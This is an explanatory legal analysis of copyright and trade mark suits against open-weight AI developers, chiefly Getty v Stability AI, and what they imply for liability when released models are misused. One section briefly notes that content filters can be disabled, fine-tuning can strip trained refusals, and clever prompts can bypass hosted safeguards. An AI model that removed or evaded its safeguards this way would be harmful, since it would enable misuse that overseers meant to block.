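# Copyright and trade mark suits against open-weight AI developers, and what they imply for liability when a released model is used to cause harm

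## Open-weight models and the ways a developer can be liable

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computers. Since January 2023, artists, photographers, authors and publishers have sued several companies that develop these models, including Stability AI, the English company that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Meta, which makes the Llama text models. Most of the claims are under copyright law, and a few are under trade mark law.

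Judges in these suits have begun to decide when a company is liable for releasing a model and for what others make with it. If someone used a downloaded model to attack a computer network or work on a biological weapon, the victims would have no copyright claim. They would have to sue in negligence or product liability, or accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the crime, and the court would have few rulings about AI models to guide it. The copyright and trade mark suits are the closest guide available, but how much each implies for such a case depends on the legal mechanism involved.

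### What the developer gives away

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations joined by a very large number of connections. The model weights are the numbers that set the connections, and they determine how the model behaves. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judgment in the English suit over Stable Diffusion, describes how the weights are produced. They start as random values. Engineers choose a measure of success, expose the network to training data (billions of captioned pictures, in this case) and adjust the weights step by step to improve the score. A user can then type a request, and the network computes a picture from it. This second stage, called inference, needs the weights but not the training data.

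Anyone with the weights file and a modest amount of code has the working model. The first public versions of Stable Diffusion went online around 22 August 2022, with the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, two websites where developers share their work. Stability AI promised in its announcement that the model would run on a consumer graphics card. Users could work offline, and more expert users could change the code or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

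A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Stability AI also offered Stable Diffusion this way, on a web service called DreamStudio. By October 2022 the company's founder was claiming more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users, against some 200,000 downloads of the open version. A later version, 1.6, appears never to have been available for download. Whether people download a model or use it on the developer's servers matters in law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone there downloads them. A British user of the web version sends requests to weights stored on a server abroad.

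A company that hosts a model can still check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms of use after launch, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. It can also filter requests. During the English suit, Stability AI blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures, and Getty then dropped its claim about those outputs. A developer cannot filter requests to a copy running on someone else's machine.

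*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes large models, gives the clearest account of what a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, so it does not learn of abuse and cannot trace an incident back to a user, and it has no accounts to close. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. If it finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, only those who choose to install it benefit.

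Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful output, can be separate from the model or part of its weights. A content filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Anyone running the model at home can leave it out, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it is included in the download, but fine-tuning can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have published thousands of text models altered to remove refusals. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data for an ordinary task.

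The contrast with hosting is not absolute, because cleverly worded prompts can get past the safeguards of hosted models too. The largest open-weight models also need so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The paper also lists benefits of release: outside researchers can test a developer's claims, hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and small language communities can adapt a model that its maker would never have adapted for them. A court judging whether a release was reasonable would need to weigh these benefits along with the danger.

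### Liability for one's own act and for someone else's

Direct liability is liability for one's own unlawful act. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is directly liable for the injury. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's unlawful act. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder, knowing that the neighbour means to use it to burgle a house, the law may hold him liable for the burglary. Unlike the driver, he is liable only if another person actually did wrong and he had a sufficient connection with that wrong, usually through what he knew or intended.

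In US copyright law the main form of secondary liability is contributory infringement, which covers helping or encouraging others to infringe. A company can face direct and contributory claims over the same conduct. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors accuse Meta of obtaining pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. MLex, a legal news service, reports that the case now includes a direct claim that Meta itself distributed the books and a contributory claim that it enabled other people to copy them. The publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in New York in May 2026, and their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally of contributory infringement.

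In UK copyright law, secondary infringement means dealing in infringing copies, for instance by importing or distributing them, with knowledge or reason to believe that they infringe. A shopkeeper who knowingly imports pirated films commits it even if he copied nothing. Despite the name, this is not secondary liability in the sense above, because he is liable for his own act of importing. Negligence can also be mistaken for secondary liability. A company may be negligent because it carelessly gave a third person the means to hurt someone, and it is then liable for its own carelessness, even though the third person caused the injury directly.

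For AI developers, the line between the two kinds of liability is disputed because it is unclear who makes a model's output. When a developer hosts a model, its own computers produce every answer. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports an opinion by an adviser to the EU's top court that Google may be liable for infringing replies from its Gemini chatbot. When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the developer may never learn that the output exists.

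### Two complaints, and the suits that make them

Rights holders make two complaints against developers, separately or together. The first is that the developer copied their works to train the model. The second is that it released a model that is itself unlawful or leads users to make unlawful things. Getty Images, the picture agency, began its English suit against Stability AI with both. It dropped the first because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It kept its claims that Stability AI had imported and distributed an unlawful article, the model itself, and that ordinary use of the model in Britain produced pictures bearing Getty's trade marks.

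The second complaint, about release, is the subject here. Whether a developer copied books without permission to train a model matters greatly to authors and AI companies, but there is no similar question in a case about a cyberattack. Release is relevant to both kinds of case, because in each a company has given the public a file and a stranger has used it.

The contributory claims against Meta belong with the training claims despite their label, because they concern how Meta obtained books rather than what Llama's users did. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs originally challenged the release too. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* records their claims that the Llama model was itself a work derived from their books and that its outputs were unlawful copies. Those claims dropped out of the case early, and the judge's June 2025 ruling dealt with training, which he held to be fair use, the US defence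 that permits some copying without a licence.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026 in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). Many concern hosted products, but some concern models that people can download. One of these is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists brought in January 2023. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) describes it as the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Its claims will not reach a hearing on summary judgment (a ruling without trial, where the key facts are not in dispute) until more than four years after the suit began. In a newer suit, EVOX Productions says that about 104,000 of its car photographs were in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability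 AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes the companies' motion.

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's English case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) listed Getty's separate American suit against Stability AI as open in December 2025. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* gives the timetable of the authors' suit against Meta, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises the publishers' suit against the company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World has the dates for a suit against the chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models.

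| Suit and court | Defendants | How users get the model | Stage in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, High Court, then Court of Appeal, England | Stability AI | Download and hosted | Judgment after trial in November 2025; Getty's appeal at the Court of Appeal | High Court; Pinsent Masons |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI*, federal court, Northern District of California | Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt, Runway | Download (Stable Diffusion); hosted (Midjourney, DeviantArt) | Exchange of expert reports; summary judgment hearing on 29 September 2027; no trial date | PayAuthors |
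| *EVOX v. Stability AI*, federal court, Central District of California | Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face, DeviantArt | Download; hosted (DeviantArt) | Requests to dismiss the claims pending; hearing on 11 January 2027 | PayAuthors |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal court, Northern District of California | Meta | Download (Llama) | Training ruling in June 2025; first summary judgment brief on file-sharing due on 11 December 2026 | AI Law Wiki |
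| *Elsevier v. Meta*, federal court, Southern District of New York | Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Download (Llama) | Complaint dated 5 May 2026 | Holland & Knight |
| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, federal court, Northern District of California | NVIDIA | Download | Last summary judgment briefs due on 23 November 2026, on the timetable of February | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |

### How far a ruling reaches

A judgment's effect on later cases depends first on which court gave it. Other courts must follow a binding ruling, and may follow a persuasive one if they find its reasoning convincing. In England the High Court must follow the Court of Appeal, but one High Court judge may depart from another with good reason. In the United States the Supreme Court binds every court on federal law, which includes copyright, and a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its region. A trial judge's ruling does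 not bind other judges. So when Stability AI asked the court in *EVOX* to dismiss the suit, it relied on a Supreme Court ruling, *Cox v. Sony*, and on one from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The rulings in *Andersen*, from another trial court in the same state, are only persuasive there.

Foreign rulings are persuasive at most. American courts don't have to follow the English judgment in *Getty*, and the law firm Mills & Reeve notes that English courts likewise don't have to follow a German regional court's ruling that might help Getty in London.

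Only the reason for a court's decision (the *ratio decidendi*) binds lower courts. Remarks that the judge could have left out without changing the result (*obiter dicta*) are only persuasive. The trial judge in *Getty*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, wrote that it was not her task to consider issues that Getty had abandoned, so her judgment does not decide whether training a model in England infringes copyright. The Third Circuit, an American appeals court, stressed that its ruling against a defunct legal research start-up was not about generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in the AI suits almost at once.

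The stage of the case matters as much. Early in a suit the defendant may ask the court to throw a claim out, and an American judge deciding that request assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. A refusal only lets the claim continue. In *Getty*, Smith refused in 2023 to dispose of the training claim before trial, and the evidence at trial then failed to support it. In the same early ruling she gave provisional views on a disputed word in the copyright statute, but when she decided the point in 2025, after full argument, she wrote that she did not consider herself bound by them. *Getty* is the only suit in the table to have gone through a trial, and even that ruling may be overturned. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Smith let Getty appeal because no UK court had faced the question before and the answer could affect software in general.

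A precedent also carries less weight in a case about a different area of law. A court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and no court's ruling on what counts as infringement binds it on that question. Such a ruling carries even less weight in the United States, because copyright is federal law while negligence is mostly state law, on which each state's highest court has the final say.

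Such rulings may still influence cases outside copyright, because the rules they apply draw on other areas of law. The US Copyright Act does not spell out when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges developed those rules themselves. They took from patent law an approach to products that have both lawful and unlawful uses. From general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, they took the older principle that someone who knowingly helps a wrongdoer may share the liability. Judges in copyright cases therefore often face questions that also arise elsewhere, such as whether the maker intended the harmful use or merely knew that some customers would engage in it, and whether it helps the maker that most customers do nothing wrong.

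The Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about internet service providers, in March 2026, and its standard soon reached AI cases. By early May a judge had applied it to NVIDIA, over scripts the company had offered that helped people obtain pirated books. According to the copyright blog Copyhype (2026), this appeared to be the first AI training case to use the new standard. By August the film studios and Midjourney were arguing over what it meant for an image generator, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. These are all copyright cases, but a judge in a negligence or aiding-and-abetting case could borrow the reasoning about intention and knowledge fairly easily, because part of it came from tort law. The English ruling on secondary infringement is harder to borrow because it depends on the meaning of "infringing copy", a phrase in a copyright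 statute that has no role in negligence law.

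## Who counts as having released a model

Before a court can decide whether releasing a model was unlawful, it has to know who released it. In *Getty*, the parties disputed who released the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 to 1.4 (together called v1.x). The weights went online on pages belonging to CompVis, a university research group in Munich, but Stability AI had supplied the computing power and announced the launch.

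A large part of the case depended on who had released v1.x, because people could download it only from GitHub or Hugging Face. Getty accepted that if Stability had not published the files there, the importation claim failed for v1.x, and so did the trade mark claim over pictures people made with the downloaded copies.

### The evidence about Stable Diffusion v1.x

Almost no witnesses could give evidence on the question, so Smith decided it mostly from documents. Getty relied on Stability's admission that it had "launched" the model in August 2022, and on messages from Emad Mostaque, the company's founder. In June 2022 Mostaque asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model". A week later he wrote to Amazon about the model "we are training" and described the CompVis team as "part of team stability now". In July he told colleagues that "we" would release the model on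 the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability.

Getty argued that a company that talks this way, raises money on a product and picks its launch date must be responsible for releasing it. Smith thought collaborators would use the same words. In a chat on 8 August, a member of LAION, the group behind the training data, had asked whether they would announce the model as a joint effort of Stability, CompVis, LAION and a fourth group, and Mostaque did not object. She found that the messages showed that Stability had helped to develop the model, but not who controlled its publication.

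Stability's own announcements helped its defence. On 10 August it wrote that Robin Rombach of the Munich group and Patrick Esser of the company Runway had led the work, and it linked to the CompVis pages for the code and the model's documentation. It linked there again on 22 August, when the model opened to the public. Getty argued that these links were active steps to make the model available, but Smith held that they only told people where to find it. The licence on the weights also supported Stability's defence, since it named the copyright owners as Rombach, Esser and "contributors". CompVis thanked Stability on its own page for a "generous compute donation".

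Stability's launch of version 2.0 in November 2022 is a useful comparison. By then Rombach had become a Stability employee, and the company sent users to "our GitHub" and offered the weights from its own Hugging Face account. Mostaque had expected a Stability GitHub page for v1.x too, but it was not in place at the August launch.

On 8 August Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, warned the group against giving the downloadable model and Stability's filtered service the same name. Someone could use the open version to make "horrible things" that the service would have blocked and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion, and it would then be hard to explain that there were two products. He suggested a separate name for the academic model. Smith treated this as further evidence of a division between Stability, the commercial partner, and CompVis, the research partner,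 and so as evidence that Stability had not released the model. The message would read differently in a safety dispute, because Passos was warning that the public would blame Stability for the unfiltered model.

Getty's remaining points were weak. A Stability employee agreed in cross-examination that the company was "responsible for those models", but he had joined more than a year after the launch and nobody had asked him what "responsible" meant. Getty also asked Smith to draw an inference from the fact that another employee, who had taken part in the chats, did not give evidence. She accepted that he might have had relevant evidence, but she would not draw an inference that contradicted the documents.

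She therefore held that Stability had no direct liability for the release of v1.x on the CompVis pages. It was responsible for v1.x where it had itself offered the model, through its programming interface and, for version 1.4, through DreamStudio. Nobody disputed that it had released the later versions: 2.0, XL (mid-2023) and 1.6 (November 2023).

This is a finding of fact about one launch, and Smith did not lay down a general test for who releases a model. But she relied on whose account held the files, whose names were on the licence and how the announcements shared out the credit, all of which a company can arrange beforehand. A cautious company could pay for a model, publicise it and leave a university group to post the weights. Whether that would protect the company depends on a claim that Getty chose not to make.

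The treatment of links may also be narrower than it looks. In *GS Media* (2016), the EU's top court held that linking to an unlawful copy of a work can itself infringe copyright, and that a person who links for profit is presumed to know that the copy is unlawful. Bacon (2026), in the High Court judgment *Roadget v Whaleco*, accepted that case as a guide to English law. But *GS Media* concerns the right to communicate a work to the public, whereas Getty's surviving copyright claim was about importing, which linking does not involve.

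### The claim Getty did not make

English law can hold one person liable for another's tort if he procured it, meaning he caused the other to commit it, or if the two acted together in a common design. Getty could have argued that CompVis committed a wrong by publishing v1.x and that Stability shared the liability on one of these grounds, but it expressly gave up any such argument, as a court order of March 2025 recorded. Smith therefore had to decide only whether Stability had done the unlawful act itself. Helping with the release would not have been enough, and she added that even commissioning or procuring it would not have made Stability directly liable.

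She relied for that point on Lord Leggatt (2024), in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another*. A brother and sister were directors of a company that sold clothes under the name "Santa Monica Polo Club", and the owner of the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks sued them personally. Parliament's list of acts that infringe a trade mark does not include telling someone else to do one of them, so a person who procures an infringement is not himself an infringer. He can be liable only as an accessory to someone else's wrong, under rules that judges made.

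An accessory is liable only if he knows the essential facts that make the act wrongful. He need not know the law, and deliberately turning a blind eye counts as knowledge. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule to two directors of a company that had infringed a trade mark. Trade mark infringement is a tort of strict liability, so a company can infringe without knowing it. The lower courts had thought that the directors could also be liable without knowledge, but the Supreme Court disagreed and cleared them both.

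Under the copyright statute, a person who authorises someone else to do certain acts, such as copying a work, is himself an infringer and can be directly liable. But importing is not among those acts, so this rule would not have saved Getty's claim about downloads.

A common design requires that another person committed a tort, that the defendant did something that helped, and that the help was part of a shared plan to do the act that turned out to be the tort. Leggatt drew these conditions from *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd*, in which activists rammed a fish farm's cage off Malta and released the tuna. An English company had let the campaign send out an appeal for money in its name and had passed on £1,730. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the company was not liable, because the trial judge had been entitled to find its contribution minimal. Fairly minor help is enough if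 it is more than trivial.

On these tests, Getty would have had a stronger case against Stability than the one it lost. Supplying the computing power to train a model is a much larger contribution than passing on £1,730, and Smith described a collaboration that extended to publicising the launch. The hard part would have been showing that CompVis had committed a tort and that Stability knew the facts that made it one. The copyright part would have failed anyway, since Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy. But she never decided whether a company that supplies the computing power for a model and publicises its release shares liability for that release.

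If Getty wins its appeal on secondary infringement and the judge's finding on who released v1.x stands, Stability could be liable for downloads of the versions it published itself, but not for the v1.x files that CompVis posted.

### Funders, fine-tuners and hosting sites

Few releases today involve only one company. A funder that leaves others to publish a model is in roughly the position Stability was in during August 2022. It has not released the model, but it may be an accessory if the release is itself a wrong and the funder knew the relevant facts. In the United States, claimants can sue several contributors at once, as EVOX has done.

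A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and posts the result from its own account has released the altered file. In *Getty*, Stability was not held responsible for files on a CompVis page, and the same reasoning gives no ground for treating the second release as the original developer's. The original developer remains responsible for the file it published, however much training the second company did.

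The EU's AI Act puts duties such as documentation on the "provider" of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trade mark. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

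CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. If nobody knows how much computing the original model took, the guidelines supply a substitute figure. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to outsiders. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, however much computing the fine-tuning uses. An outsider who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification.

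The modification that matters most for safety is training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, so a person who does it and republishes the weights will normally fall far below the one-third threshold. They might still count as a provider under the underlying test if the change greatly increased the danger, but the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps its duties when others build its model into products for the EU market, unless it has expressly excluded that market. Providers owe these duties to regulators, and being a provider does not by itself make a company liable to compensate anyone.

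*Roadget v Whaleco* is a recent guide to the position of hosting sites such as Hugging Face in England. The clothing company Shein sued the online marketplace Temu over photographs that sellers had posted, and the judge, Mrs Justice Bacon, rejected the claim in August 2026. Temu knew in a general way that some sellers posted infringing pictures, but with millions of listings it could not know about a particular one until somebody pointed it out. It had not authorised infringement either, because authorising an act means granting, or claiming to grant, the right to do it, and merely making the act possible is not enough.

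Bacon also considered the hosting defence, which protects a site from damages if its role is technical and passive and it acts quickly once it learns of unlawful content. CMS's *High Court bolsters online marketplace defence to copyright claims* reports that Temu would have qualified, although her decision did not depend on this point. Samsung lost the defence in an earlier case over apps for its smartwatches. Its staff had reviewed the apps by hand, and the company had encouraged developers to make them and promoted some.

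A site that only stores model files is in a similar position to Temu. If it promotes particular models or helps their makers prepare a launch, its position moves closer to Samsung's. Stability's announcement of 10 August 2022 quoted a Hugging Face engineer who was happy to collaborate with CompVis and Stability on releasing the model safely. Getty did not sue Hugging Face, so Smith had no reason to consider whether this collaboration went beyond hosting.

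### When the complaint is about harm

Suppose that a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack and the victim sues. The victim has to prove which file the attacker used before arguing about anyone's conduct. It may have been the developer's original weights, or a version that a stranger altered and reposted under another name. Each is a separate release, possibly by a different person. *Getty* shows how hard it can be to prove which one was involved, even with a famous model, a named defendant and an agreed search of the defendant's documents on this point. If the publisher is a small research group, it may have little money to pay damages.

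The ruling's strict distinction between doing an act and helping with it would matter less in a negligence claim, because Smith was applying statutes that list the infringing acts and negligence has no such list. If a court held that a funder owed the victim a duty of care, the funder could be liable for its own carelessness, for example in insisting on a launch before anyone had tested the model. Accessory liability also applies to negligence. In *Brooke v Bool*, a 1928 case that Leggatt discusses, a man got his lodger to help him look for a gas leak, the lodger used a naked flame, and the man was liable for the explosion.

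A funder and a laboratory would share a plan to publish the model, but they would almost never share a plan with the attacker, whom they have probably never met. So the victim would have to show that publication was itself negligent and that the funder knew the facts that made it so. The obvious evidence would be test results showing that the model gave real help with attacks. A funder that had read them would be in a much worse position than one with no reason to suspect a problem, but a funder could not protect itself by deliberately refusing to look.

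## Whether model weights are an infringing copy

Stability AI itself published versions 2.0 and XL of Stable Diffusion, so Getty could make its main copyright argument for those versions. Getty argued that the weights file was an unlawful article, like a pirated DVD. If that is right, the publisher is liable for distributing the file, whether or not users make infringing pictures with it.

Smith rejected the argument in November 2025, and Getty appealed.

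### What the 1988 Act forbids

Getty relied on three sections of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Under section 22, a person infringes copyright by importing an infringing copy into the United Kingdom, unless it is for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers people who deal in infringing copies, for example by selling, distributing or possessing them in the course of a business. Neither section applies unless the person knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy.

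Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. An article is also an infringing copy if somebody has imported it into the United Kingdom, or proposes to, and "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Without the import rule, a pirate could press discs in a country with weak copyright law and ship them to London.

Getty had to rely on a hypothetical because the training had happened outside the United Kingdom, on Amazon's cloud computers. Stability had downloaded the pictures in the dataset and stored them there, and the processors that adjusted the weights had held temporary copies in memory. Getty argued that this copying would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain, and that the weights were an infringing copy because the same process had made them. It did not claim that the weights still contained any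 of its photographs.

In part H of the judgment, Smith accepted Getty's argument that an "article" can be intangible, but rejected its argument that an article can be an "infringing copy" without ever having contained a copy.

### Why a file can be an article

Stability argued that an "article" is a physical object, since nobody can import or possess information in the way they can import or possess goods. Smith thought the word had no clear meaning without context. People speak of an article of clothing, but also of a newspaper article and an article of faith.

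She found the context in section 17, which says that copying a work includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant a floppy disk or a magnetic tape, and today people keep copies in the cloud. English courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", so they apply it to later technology unless its wording ties it to the past. Since cloud storage serves the same purpose as a disk, Smith held that an electronic copy stored there can be an infringing copy, and therefore an article. Otherwise these sections would not protect an author against a trader who handled pirated works only as files.

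Stability's authorities on importing and possessing came from other settings. One was a case about shoes, in which the judge said that importation happened when the goods physically arrived. Another concerned the common law's reluctance to treat information as property, but Parliament has created copyright despite that reluctance. Stability also wanted Smith to read the parliamentary debates on the 1988 Act. Courts consult these only when a statute is ambiguous, obscure or leads to absurdity, and she held that none of these conditions was met. She added that the passages seemed to be mostly about broadcasts and cable programmes.

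This part of the ruling matters well beyond AI. If Smith had accepted Stability's reading, sections 22 and 23 would not have covered downloaded files, even plainly pirated ones.

### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about chips that let PlayStation consoles run pirated games. While such a game was running, the console's memory held pieces of it, each for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the console's memory chip was an infringing copy for as long as it contained a piece of the game. Getty quoted his remark that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition" and argued that a model can likewise be an infringing copy without keeping its training pictures.

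Smith read the case differently. She held that an article need not still contain a copy but must have contained one at some point, as the memory chip had and the weights had not. In her view, the phrase "infringing copy" keeps some of the ordinary meaning of "copy", even though section 27 defines it. She also held that "making" an intangible article means producing the finished record of the information, not the learning that came before, so it was not enough that the training copies existed while the weights were being adjusted.

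The ruling depends on technical evidence that Getty did not challenge. Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared the LAION-5B dataset, which is about 220 terabytes, with the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4, which are 3.44 gigabytes. The weights file has less than one byte for each of the dataset's more than five billion pictures, so it cannot hold them all.

The training process also makes it unlikely that the weights retain much of any one picture. The software compresses each picture, adds random noise and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the noise. It does this for a small batch of pictures at a time. Different pictures may push the weights in different directions, so the weights move consistently only where many pictures push them the same way. This is how the network learns general patterns such as the look of a beach or a face.

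Sometimes a model memorises a training item, meaning that it keeps enough of the item to reproduce it. The experts agreed that the most likely cause is repetition, either from many copies of the same picture in the dataset or from training for too long, especially on pictures unlike the rest. They also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images. But Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of the photographs in the case.

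Getty's best argument was about policy. If a company may copy millions of photographs abroad and then import the product of that copying, British copyright is easy to avoid. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy, but this assumes the point in dispute. The breadth of Getty's reading is a better reason to reject it. Popple and Acton, lawyers at the firm Taylor Wessing, warn that it could extend to any article made with the benefit of an infringing work at any stage. If a furniture maker photocopied a design manual without permission, studied it and built a chair, the chair could then be an infringing copy of the manual, which few people would accept. Getty could reply that in training the copying and the making happen at the same time, while the furniture maker finishes copying before he starts on the chair, but it is not obvious why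 the timing should matter so much.

### What the fallback findings mean for open-weight models

Smith then made findings of fact in case she was wrong about the law. If the weights were infringing copies, each download in the United Kingdom was an import, and there had been many, perhaps millions. Section 27 does not specify who must do the importing, so for that definition it did not matter whether the user or Stability imported the file. Stability had also distributed the model in the course of its business by offering it on Hugging Face. Smith applied this finding to versions 2, XL and 1.6, although 1.6 is not on her list of the models available there.

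By contrast, people who used the hosted service, DreamStudio, received no copy of the model, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. Smith held that providing software remotely, whether through DreamStudio or Stability's programming interface, could never be secondary infringement, whatever "infringing copy" meant. Taylor Wessing (2025) observed that a Getty victory on this point would have meant "business as usual" for companies that serve British customers from servers outside the country.

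A developer could therefore avoid liability by keeping its model closed, without removing any photographs from its training data, while a company that released the weights of an identical model would infringe. The developer would also have to keep the weights on servers outside Britain. If it stored them in Britain, it would have imported them for its business and would possess them there, and sections 22 and 23 cover those acts.

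Stability would also have lost on knowledge. Smith relied on its staff's knowledge that the company had trained on pictures taken from the web without the owners' consent, some of which bore Getty's watermark. In an internal chat in June 2022, colleagues discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and predicted "a ton of noise" over copyrighted training data even if the company turned out to be in the clear. In February 2023, three weeks after Getty's first letter of claim arrived, an employee wrote that none of the models then in development could be released because of issues that included copyright. A developer can therefore have the required knowledge while the legal question is still open.

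Customers would also risk liability. A British design studio that keeps the weights on its own computers possesses them in the course of a business, and a judgment for Getty would give it reason to believe that they were infringing copies. A hobbyist who downloaded the same file for private use would not have infringed by importing it. All the versions in the case were out of service by December 2025, but this did not affect the copies that people had already downloaded.

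### The appeal

In a short High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on every ground. She called the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might disagree, and said that Getty had a real prospect of success. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubted that the question was purely legal, given what Getty had conceded about memorisation. The concession does limit the appeal, because the judges have to assume that no Getty photograph is in the weights and so cannot decide what would follow if one were.

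Pinsent Masons reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. Popple and Acton say a decision usually comes one to two months after the hearing, which would put judgment between mid-December and mid-January.

Getty's main complaint is that section 27 defines "infringing copy" by how an article was made, without requiring the result to be a copy, so Smith should not have brought in the meaning of "copy" from section 17. It also says that she looked only at the finished model, ignored its development, and never analysed what "making" means. It argues that she reasoned in a circle when she said that the section does not cover a process ending in something other than an infringing copy. Getty has the stronger argument on the wording of section 27, but Stability has the stronger one on the purpose of a statute about copying.

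Stability can also defend the result by asking the court to reconsider whether an article can be intangible. Popple and Acton thought it likely to do so, and said it did not need a separate appeal. They thought it quite possible that the judges would agree with Stability, particularly if they were willing to read the parliamentary debates. That would protect developers of open-weight models more than the current ruling does, because sections 22 and 23 would not apply to downloads even if the file did contain a pirated work. Rights holders would have to rely on the rules on primary infringement, such as those on copying a work or communicating it to the public. Popple and Acton suspect that Parliament meant those rules to cover intangible cases anyway.

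Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that even if Getty wins its appeal, a court would have to decide whether making the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Stability accepted at trial that at least some of Getty's pictures were used in training, but it could argue that an exception in the Act would have covered the copying.

### When the weights do contain a copy

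A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the question that Getty had left out. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced more or less intact in response to simple requests. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained reproductions of them. The lyrics were spread across the weights as probabilities and not stored as text, but the court held that this made no difference, because the law covers reproduction in any form and a user could retrieve the words with a prompt. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them, but the court held that it did not cover copies that stay in the model after the analysis is done.

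The two judgments are easier to reconcile because Smith had no memorised work in front of her. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the issue is hard because a model does not store works as a hard drive does, yet can reproduce some of them exactly. Smith's test is whether the article has ever "consisted of/stored/contained a copy". A model that has memorised lyrics could well meet it, because she read "any medium" widely. But she also described the weights as purely the product of learnt patterns, and a developer would argue that a memorised song is just an unusually strong pattern.

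The Munich court found copies inside OpenAI's models even though OpenAI only hosted them. If a model contains a work, keeping the weights private does not make the copy lawful. Releasing the weights adds to the problem, because every download makes another copy.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on training generative AI. It said that whether weights infringe depends on whether the model has retained or memorised a substantial amount of protected expression from the work. If it has, anyone who copies the weights, including by downloading them, could infringe even if they had no part in the training, unless a defence such as fair use applies. The Office's reports do not bind courts, but judges often consult them.

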